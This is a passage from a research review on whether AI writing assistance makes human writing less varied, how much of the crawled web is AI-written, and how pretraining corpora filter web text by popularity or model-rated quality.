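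Stories from all-human chains averaged 0.53 on this measure, compared with 0.19 for all-AI chains. Readers rated the AI stories more creative, at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the human stories. The table shows how diverse the final stories were when people did only one kind of job.

| Job done by people | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.278 |
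| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Reviewing added little because the AI reviser could ignore the advice. Revising added the most, perhaps because no AI edited the text afterwards, but these stories had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54. Planning offered a better balance, since it preserved much of the variety and the stories' creativity ratings weren't detectably different from those of all-AI stories.

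The results for first drafts are the most relevant to scoring tools, because many of these tools revise drafts people have already written. Drafts by people were much more varied at first than drafts by AI, but their diversity fell by 0.076 over two rounds of AI review and revision. A tool that helped people plan and then left the writing to them might reduce variety less.

Stories also converged in the all-human chains, where diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the final version. In one of these chains, a reviser brought an off-topic draft back to its prompt, which made the story better but probably also more like the others. Li and colleagues had only about 24 chains of each kind and used an old model, set to be less random than its default. The effect of each job could differ with a current model.

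### Why the results differ

The amount of AI text people accept seems to affect the results within a single experiment, but it doesn't explain why results differ between experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Share of text from AI | Variety compared with people writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He, essays | GPT-3 | 36% | No clear change |
| Padmakumar and He, essays | InstructGPT | 32% | Lower |
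| Su, Rimell and colleagues, essays with ordinary chatbot | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | No clear change |
| Jo and Raghavan, pitches paid for originality | GPT-5 mini | 67% (median) | Somewhat lower |
| Jo and Raghavan, pitches paid for quality | GPT-5 mini | 87% (median) | Lower |

The researchers counted AI text in different ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, InstructGPT reduced variety while supplying less of the text than GPT-3 or Gemini. The difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is good evidence that the choice of model matters, because the same writers used both in the same way. The Gemini results are less directly comparable because the task, the form of help and the measure of variety all differed.

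What people ask a model to do can matter as well. When a model revised finished essays, specific instructions made the depth of their arguments more varied instead of less, as Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Johnson, Duckworth and Green compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the words were more varied but the ideas were more alike, and three controlled experiments indicated that AI use can cause this combination. The short stories in Jo and Raghavan's study fit the same pattern. By the time people submitted them, word-based measures showed almost no difference between stories written with and without AI, but embedding-based measures still showed one. A scoring tool that encouraged unusual wording might therefore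 make posts look more varied while their ideas converged.

The reward is the factor most relevant to engagement scoring, but none of these experiments showed writers a predicted-engagement score. The closest comparison is the group Jo and Raghavan paid for quality, who had to judge for themselves how well a draft met the rubric. With a live score, they could see which changes to make, and they might follow it more closely than they followed the rubric.

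Researchers could test this by repeating the camera-pitch experiment with a score beside the draft. Some writers would see a prediction of readers' interest, and others would see a score that also rewarded being different from the other pitches. If only the first score made the pitches more alike, the problem would be what the tool rewards, and its developers could fix it without removing the score.

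## Human texts revised by models, and writing since ChatGPT

In most writing experiments, nobody can know what a person would have written without the model's help. Researchers avoid this problem by asking a model to revise texts that people finished before ChatGPT existed and comparing each revision with its original. But this doesn't show how often people accept such revisions, so researchers also study how published writing has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

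*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined both human texts revised by models and writing since ChatGPT, using more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Like the other research on revision and word use since ChatGPT, it concerns AI help in general, and nobody in it revised towards an engagement score.

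### Measuring variety in complexity

Sourati and colleagues calculated five features of each text. Four describe its vocabulary: the ratio of distinct words to all words, the number of words that occur only once, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, and how evenly usage is spread across different words. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. They then measured the variance of these features across a collection. A low variance means the texts are about equally complex.

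Texts can be alike in this sense and have nothing else in common. "The cat sat on the mat" and "a dog ran to a park" share no words, but each has five distinct words out of six, so the ratio of distinct words to total words has zero variance. Several of the features also depend on text length, so their variance could fall just because texts became more similar in length.

### Same meaning, less variety

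To test rewriting, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They used 12 instructions, such as to rephrase the text or make it more concise. The revisions mostly kept the original content. Across all the datasets used for rewriting, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and revisions were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by hand and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average.

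The revised texts varied less in complexity, with variance falling by 21–50% according to the paper's summary. The main results cover twelve comparisons using two of the instructions, and variance fell significantly in ten of them. It fell most, by about half, when Llama rephrased Reddit stories, but seems to have risen by 23% when Llama revised the grammar of abstracts.

These figures describe collections in which a model revised every text. Suppose it revises only one text in five and lowers the variance in complexity among those by 30%. If the revised texts are as complex on average as the others, the variance of the whole collection falls by 6%. If revision also makes texts more complex, the difference in averages between revised and unrevised texts adds variance, and a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations would cancel the fall. A tool could therefore make its users' writing more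 alike for some time before measurements of the whole platform showed it.

### Clues about the author

Revision also removed some of the clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer people's traits from their original texts, which included speeches by 710 members of the US Congress and 2,348 student essays, then applied the classifiers to AI revisions. The table gives F1 scores, which are higher when a classifier finds more of the people in a category and mistakenly includes fewer others. A perfect score is 1.

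| Trait | Original texts | Revised texts | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The true loss may be smaller, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on revisions might find other clues. Some of the links between words and traits that Sourati and colleagues count as lost also barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, went from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant.

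The classifiers' mistakes followed a pattern. After revision, they more often identified authors as older, as men and as Democrats, including authors who were Republicans. This suggests the models replaced some of the authors' individual style with a particular style of their own.

### Revisions that move in one direction

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares AI revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

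They plotted the embeddings of the essays before and after revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, all in much the same direction, and into a region that no student's essay had occupied. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

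Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as less diverse, but the common direction in which the essays moved is mainly evidence that the models share a bias. Two essays that move the same distance in the same direction end up as far apart as they started.

They report that essays shifted even when they asked only for grammar edits. But the models also had the expert's feedback on claims, evidence and reasoning, which gave them a reason to change the content. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 on one embedding measure with the feedback, compared with 0.013 without it. For Gemini the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. The results for "minimal" edits are even harder to interpret, because the prompt was to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

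Even a small edit can change what an essay argues. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. While editing the grammar, Claude changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but removed the "perhaps".

### More neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 27 used it heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

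The study assigned access to AI at random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays would then have been more neutral even without AI. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone.

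Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training models on human ratings may push them towards text that convinces most people, which they compare to clickbait. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, ordinary chatbots may already do some of what an engagement-scoring assistant is designed to do.

### Has published writing become more uniform?

To see whether published writing had changed, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in complexity of Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles from the website Patch. They fitted a trend to each series that allowed for a jump at ChatGPT's launch and a change of slope afterwards.

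The slope fell in all three. Abstracts had already been growing more uniform, and after the launch their variance fell nearly three times as fast. Only Patch had a significant immediate drop. Reddit's estimated immediate change was an increase, though it could be due to chance. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) and the paper's own discussion nevertheless describe a sharp drop coinciding with ChatGPT's introduction. ChatGPT is also a doubtful explanation for the drop at Patch, since few local reporters can have relied on it within weeks of its release.

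Sourati and colleagues then tested whether the share of texts that an AI detector flagged in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model used data from the previous 20 months and estimated about 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and concluded that the writing had not become more uniform. The main evidence is that vocabulary became more varied. One measure, based on how long a paper runs before its words start to repeat, rose by 18.9% from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026.

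But this is variety within each paper, and texts can gain richer vocabularies while becoming more similar to one another, as petitions on Change.org did. A better test of homogenization is the share of four-word sequences that appear in more than one paper, which Kosch and colleagues measured in equal-sized samples from each year. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% in 2026. The small increase began before ChatGPT was released and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

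### The spread of AI-favoured words

Some words are far more common in AI text than in human writing, so their spread can reveal AI influence that broader measures miss. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified such words by giving GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language. Juzek compared the model's continuations with the real ones and scored each word w by

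LPR(w) = log(m(w) / h(w)),

where m(w) is the share of AI continuations that contain the word and h(w) is the share of human ones, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 AI continuations and only 16 human ones, for a score of 5.75. The model also overused verbs with this meaning in 23 other languages.

Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 words the model most overused in each language became 15.1% more common in news on average, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, ranging from an 88.9% rise in Romanian to a 33.2% fall in Persian. Juzek couldn't control for changes in which news sites the collection covered, and these could account for some of the differences.

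In CHI papers, the frequency of "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. In 2024, "delve" was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models, so quotations of AI output can't explain the rise. But many researchers may have pasted in chatbot text without adopting its vocabulary in their own writing.

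Unscripted speech provides better evidence of adoption. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) have extended their data to April 2026, with 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from words that it neither favours nor avoids and whose popularity had followed a similar trend before its release. They used the later trend in these words to estimate how common the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT.

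In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The difference was only 9% in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, and "delve" was slightly less common than expected in sports podcasts. Use of "delve" later fell below the estimate in science and technology podcasts too, after people began to recognize it as an AI word and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than estimated.

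*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) studied AI-associated words in unscripted English. The frequency of plainer words such as "explore" and "understand" hardly changed in its data.

### How far ChatGPT is responsible

Over the same years, CHI also replaced its page limits with a word limit (in 2021), more than doubled its number of papers (by 2026), and turned towards research on AI. Kosch and colleagues estimate that word length and related measures began to shift in 2021 or 2022, before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. They conclude that AI accelerated a change already under way. Juzek likewise found that some AI-favoured words had slowly been becoming more common before 2022.

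The podcast study by Yakura and colleagues makes a stronger case for cause and effect. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly. The rise was smaller for words it favours less strongly. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out on one of 28 earlier dates, the words it favours most showed no comparable rise. A general fashion for formal language would be unlikely to match both the release date and the model's preferences so well.

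They also tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. A chatbot described pictures to 496 participants, using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the synonym they had seen 58% of the time and the other one 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed the pattern. The experiment shows that a brief chat can influence word choice for a few minutes, but not how long the effect lasts.

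Even if ChatGPT caused these words to spread, that doesn't mean writing became less varied. Suppose 95% of writers use "explore" in a certain kind of sentence and 5% use "delve". Two randomly chosen writers will use the same word about 90% of the time. If "delve" rises to 30%, that falls to 58%. The spread of an AI-favoured word makes this choice more uniform only once most writers use it. Juzek also notes that the spread of similar words across languages doesn't show that the languages are becoming more alike overall.

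### Habits that a filter can't remove

Developers can use an AI detector to keep AI text out of a pretraining corpus, but even a perfect detector would keep text by people who had picked up a model's habits. Suppose people used a certain word 10 times per million words before chatbots and now use it 14.4 times, a rise of 44%. Suppose also that AI text uses it 100 times per million and makes up a fifth of the corpus. Without a filter, the corpus contains the word about 31.5 times per million. Removing all the AI text lowers this to 14.4 rather than the original 10, because people now use the word more often.

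Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw Sourati and colleagues' study, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that people who don't use AI are also starting to write more like it. This is a plausible guess, since none of the study's tests separated users from non-users.

Researchers had hoped that fresh human writing would limit model collapse by giving training data a source independent of earlier models. Yakura and colleagues see a risk for future models if people now borrow from those earlier models, because human writing is then no longer fully independent. They didn't train a model on the changed language, so they can't say how large the risk is.

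The vocabulary changes are probably too small to matter much on their own. Even in 2026, "underscore" made up only about one word in 8,000 in CHI papers, and the decline of "delve" suggests that people can drop a word once they associate it with AI. A model's way of building an argument or opening a post might be harder for readers to recognize than individual words, and those habits could affect variety more. The experiment with synonyms tested only individual words, so it doesn't show whether people also pick up these larger habits.

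## AI-written text in the crawled web

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived the public web since 2008. It saves a new snapshot about once a month, and anyone can download it. The October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers train the most widely used language models partly on filtered text from these snapshots, so AI-written pages in the archive can end up in a pretraining corpus.

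Common Crawl misses much of the internet because it can't collect pages behind a login or inside an app, and it stays out of sites that block crawlers. Visokay and colleagues point out that these limits exclude many of the major social media platforms. The archive can therefore include a petition or blog post, but it probably misses many of the LinkedIn posts and Facebook ads that scoring tools help to write.

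### A quarter of crawlable pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because AI detectors are unreliable on short passages. In August 2026, about 24% of the remaining pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

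AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which gives a domain a high score if many other high-scoring domains link to it. Among the top 900 or so domains, which include Wikimedia and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. Among the least-linked 90% of domains, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, the share was 27.5%. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but about 6% on .gov and .edu domains.

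A raw count of flagged pages can be badly wrong, because detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and e is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, the share it flags is

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e,

which means that

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

To estimate the false positive rate, e, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, the freely available model Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when very little web text came from language models. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To estimate the detection rate, s, they used texts they knew came from language models. Open Pangram flagged about 72.5% of the fully AI-generated English texts but only 36.3% of those in other languages.

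If the detector flags 25% of English pages, the true share of AI pages with these error rates is about 30%. If the detector instead catches 90% of AI pages, the true share is 24%. Visokay and colleagues use a more complex statistical model that lets the error rates vary with the kind of page, but their estimate depends on s in the same way.

Their 95% credible interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks too narrow. The value of s for languages other than English comes from one collection of texts written by models from around 2023. The statistical model also implies that Binoculars, a second detector meant to provide independent information about English pages, flagged AI text on real web pages hardly more often than human text. The estimate thus depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

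### Why other estimates differ

Other estimates of the AI-written share range from 10% to about 50%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived pages from the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites instead of single pages in *DeGenTWeb*.

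| Study | Texts counted | What counts as AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | Generated or edited by AI | 24% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | Detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 35% (July 2026) |
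| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Generated or assisted by AI | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | More than half the text, for two of three detectors | 50% (early 2026) |
| He and Govindan | English websites with at least 15 pages of prose | Most or all of the site's prose | 20.9% (January to July 2026) |

Estimates of how much web text is AI-written differ most between studies of all pages and studies of only new ones. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 pages, 720 from before ChatGPT's release and 280 from after it. If AI wrote 35% of the newer pages, it wrote 98 of them, or 9.8% of the archive. If 100 new pages then replace 100 of the pre-ChatGPT ones, AI's share of the archive rises to 13.3%, even though its share of new pages is still 35%.

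Pew's two figures fit this example almost exactly, but the 35% may be too high for new pages in general. The Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and dated pages may be more likely than others to contain AI text. *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that 636 million of the 2.29 billion pages in one snapshot, or 28%, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. Some of those addresses may hold old text, but three years of such additions suggest that pages published since ChatGPT's release make up well over 28% of the archive. If so, and if AI wrote 10% of the whole archive, it wrote less than 35% of the newer pages.

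The share of AI text also depends on the kind of page. Graphite defines AI text more strictly than Dolezal and colleagues do but found a higher share, probably because publishers can use AI to produce articles cheaply and in bulk. The stricter definition made little difference in Graphite's sample, since one of its detectors found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles.

The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% estimate for English-only pages is harder to explain. Both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, from snapshots a month apart. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so with an assumed 1% false-alarm rate and the 72.5% catch rate would raise its figure only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also dropped the 42% of archived pages that had too little usable text. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of such pages and the detector flagged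 none of them, excluding them would raise the figure to about 22%. The rest of the gap may come from different thresholds, or from menus and footers, which Visokay and colleagues removed before running the detector.

### Has growth stopped?

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Axios took this as a sign that machine writing may have a limit. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text on the web as a whole was growing faster than ever over the same period.

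Both can be true, because AI pages keep replacing older human ones. But in the example with 1,000 pages, the AI share of the archive rises by the same 3.5 points each year, while the growth Visokay and colleagues measured nearly doubled. This difference probably means that either AI text is still spreading among pages that aren't articles, such as company websites, or people are using AI to rewrite existing pages.

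A plateau could also appear because detectors miss text from newer models. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with the latest version of an AI website builder, and their Binoculars-based method identified none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They suspect that newer models caused a dip in their data for late 2025, and they treat their estimate of 20.9% as a lower bound.

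This explanation is less likely for Graphite, whose three commercial detectors each missed less than 2% of test articles on average. Models released as recently as 2026 wrote some of those articles. But the test used complete articles that models wrote from summaries, so it doesn't show how well the detectors handle AI drafts that people have edited.

Graphite guesses that publishers held back on AI articles because these do badly in search results. On Bing in 2025, He and Govindan found little sign of this, with a median rank of 12 for mostly machine-written sites and 11 for others.

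### Variety in meaning

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web becomes less varied as AI text spreads. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they calculated the average similarity between pairs of newly archived pages. Pages tended to be more alike in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). Across all months, average similarity was 33% higher among AI-generated or AI-assisted pages (0.0701) than among the others (0.0526). Both numbers are low because two random web pages rarely share a topic.

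Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would have reduced the web's overall variety only slightly. When AI writes 35% of pages, only about 12% of random pairs of pages are both AI-written. If all other pairs are as similar as two human pages, average similarity rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or about 4%.

AI sites may also resemble one another because of who runs them. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 59.9% of others. They also found 18 sites, on subjects such as recipes and home decoration, that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them, all credited to fictitious authors. An owner who published that many posts without AI might also produce similar pages, but few could afford to.

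Length is another possible cause. Visokay and colleagues estimate that long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text, and some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores regardless of topic. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. Mean pairwise similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words with one embedding model, but barely changed with another.

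An increase in length can make texts appear more homogeneous. Liu and Shu found that answers on two technical question-and-answer sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the answers had also become longer. When they replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, similarity rose at least as much, so length alone could account for the increase.

Liu and Shu didn't test the embedding model that Dolezal and colleagues used, so the simplest check on that study would be to compare pages of equal length. They also list the study of Change.org petitions among those at risk of being skewed by differences in length, since petitions grew longer once people had the AI tool. Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas made short stories more alike held up with all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tested.

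### Variety in style

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in stylistic variety. The correlation between the amount of AI text and similarity in style was 0.24 (p = 0.17). With only 33 months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one as strong as the effect they found for meaning.

Their measure of style was also crude. They listed every three-character sequence in the first 2,000 characters of each page ("delve" contains "del", "elv" and "lve"), then divided the number of sequences two pages shared by the number that appeared in either. A habit such as writing "it's not X, it's Y" would hardly affect this measure, because most of the phrase's three-character sequences are common in any English text.

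Sourati and colleagues did find that writing had become more uniform, but they measured the complexity of vocabulary and grammar within single genres, such as local news. This change could easily go undetected in a sample that mixes shop pages, blogs and instruction manuals. Kosch and colleagues offer another explanation for such conflicting findings. Many experiments compare a model's output with human writing, but in real life some people use AI much more than others, and many edit what it gives them. Published writing may therefore stay more varied than the models' output.

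Some of the loss may also have happened before Dolezal and colleagues' data begin. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes classifiers that infer scientists' native languages from their English papers. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied, but most of the decline came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. The further decline after language models arrived wasn't statistically significant.

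Pew's data give more direct evidence that writing habits typical of AI are spreading. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023. The use of a group of words that AI models favour, including "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000 words.

The rise in these words was less steady than the starting point makes it look. Their frequency had already reached 21.4 by the second half of 2023, so most of the increase came within months. The early 2023 figure can include only pages published in the first few months after ChatGPT's release, and the sample may not have contained many of them. Em dashes instead became slightly less common at first, then rose quickly from 2025.

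### Text revised for engagement

None of these studies estimates how much web text was revised with an engagement-scoring assistant, because detectors can't tell such text from other AI text. The 24% isn't an upper limit, since a writer can raise a rule-based score like CoSchedule's by hand, which leaves no AI text to detect. A site owner's motive doesn't show whether they used such an assistant either. The owner of the 18 linked sites presumably wanted visitors, but could have filled them with chatbot articles that no tool had scored.

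The companies that make scoring tools are best placed to fill this gap. If they keep their users' drafts, they could search Common Crawl for the published versions and count the pages that users had revised to raise a score. This would work better for blog posts than for headlines, since unrelated pages often have the same short headline.

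## Popularity as a filter for training data

Developers discard most of a crawl before training, so a language model may never learn from a page that a crawler has saved. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with everything Common Crawl had archived before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens, and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Text revised by scoring tools could therefore be common on the web but rare in training data, or the reverse, depending on which pages the filters keep.

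### From crawl to corpus

The first step is to extract the text of each page from its HTML, leaving out menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues tested this step and the later ones by training otherwise identical models on different versions of the data. They scored the models on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Models trained on text from two thorough extraction tools scored about 24, compared with 20.7 for models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

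Simple rules then remove spam and other unusable pages. Another program removes duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times. A classifier scores the quality of the remaining pages. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10%, and their models did worse when they kept 15% or 20%.

Developers also decide how much web text to mix with other sources. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar material improved models trained on three weaker web collections, but it lowered the score for Li and colleagues' own collection from 31.1 to 29.9. Good filtering can therefore matter more than adding respected sources.

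### Votes on Reddit

OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to choose pages for WebText, the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains that Common Crawl had serious quality problems and that checking pages by hand would have cost too much. OpenAI instead collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This produced 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents.

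The threshold was low, since a Reddit post starts with one point. People were also voting on the post, including the title the user gave the link, and may not have read the linked page. Radford and colleagues took the votes as a sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A tool that made a page more popular on Reddit would have improved the page's chances of entering WebText, but the links stop in December 2017, years before AI writing tools became common.

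DataComp-LM uses votes less directly. Li and colleagues trained their quality classifier on about 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Some of the good examples were high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. The others came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes DataComp-LM's instruction data as generated by language models.

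Votes therefore had only an indirect effect on which pages the developers kept. They helped determine the examples of good text used to train the classifier, which then favoured pages with similar words and word pairs.

A model trained on data filtered this way scored 41.0. Li and colleagues also tried OpenWebText2, a later collection based on WebText's method, as the good examples. That led to a score of 34.7, the lowest of the four sets they compared. Pages that Reddit users linked to were apparently poor examples of good training data. Explanations that Reddit users voted for may have been better, but this comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the AI-written answers.

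Filtering websites by popularity worked no better. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter. AI text is less common on heavily linked sites, so a PageRank filter would remove some of it, but the model trained on the remaining pages would be weaker.

### Language models as judges of quality

Several open corpora from 2025 and 2026 filter pages using a language model's ratings instead of readers' votes. Many follow the method of FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 web corpus. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings, as *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes. The classifier needs little enough compute to run on an entire crawl.

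*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a Portuguese version trained on about 110,000 documents that a model had rated. In Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares an educational classifier with a simpler classifier of the type used in DataComp-LM. The educational classifier kept 136.9 billion words and the simpler one kept 170.6 billion, but the model trained on the educational classifier's selection was more accurate.

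*IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model trained partly on DataComp-LM's web text, so Reddit votes from years ago still have some influence on what the model learns. Its developers filtered that text again with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The text dates from before 2023, so it contains very little chatbot writing. The developers deliberately added AI text as synthetic textbooks. In the first stage of training, they accepted textbooks with an educational score above 2.0, while web pages needed more than 2.75.

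Commercial developers publish much less about their corpora, so they could be using clicks or votes in ways that outsiders can't see.

Educational classifiers seem to favour at least some AI-edited text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restructure 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose even more. Between 5% and 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or lower now passed a standard cut-off of 3.

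Part of the problem seems to come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. When students rated 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B, their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Even a modest preference for AI-edited pages can matter when a filter keeps few pages. In an invented example, quality scores follow a bell curve, the filter accepts 10% of ordinary pages, and AI editing raises a page's score by 0.3 standard deviations. The filter then accepts about 16% of edited pages. If a quarter of the crawl is AI-edited, the share rises to about 35% of the pages the filter keeps.

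Editing for engagement might have the opposite effect. An encyclopedia's style is close to that of the text an educational classifier scores highly, but a blog post revised to get more shares could become less informative and score lower than the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested only Wikipedia-style rewriting.

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined YouTube comments into longer documents and ran them through filters like those used for pretraining, including one that removes documents with similar meanings. The filters removed the least text from comments that people wrote in 2018 and 2019 and from AI comments by several models that each wrote about a different aspect of the video. They removed more from less varied AI comments. Educational scores were similar for all the groups.

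A filter that compares meanings can therefore remove text that is too similar to other text, whoever wrote it. Of the filters discussed here, it is the most likely to counteract homogenization. But Li and colleagues found that such a filter slightly lowered their models' scores, from 27.5 to 27.1, and left it out of their final corpus.

### Training models on popular posts

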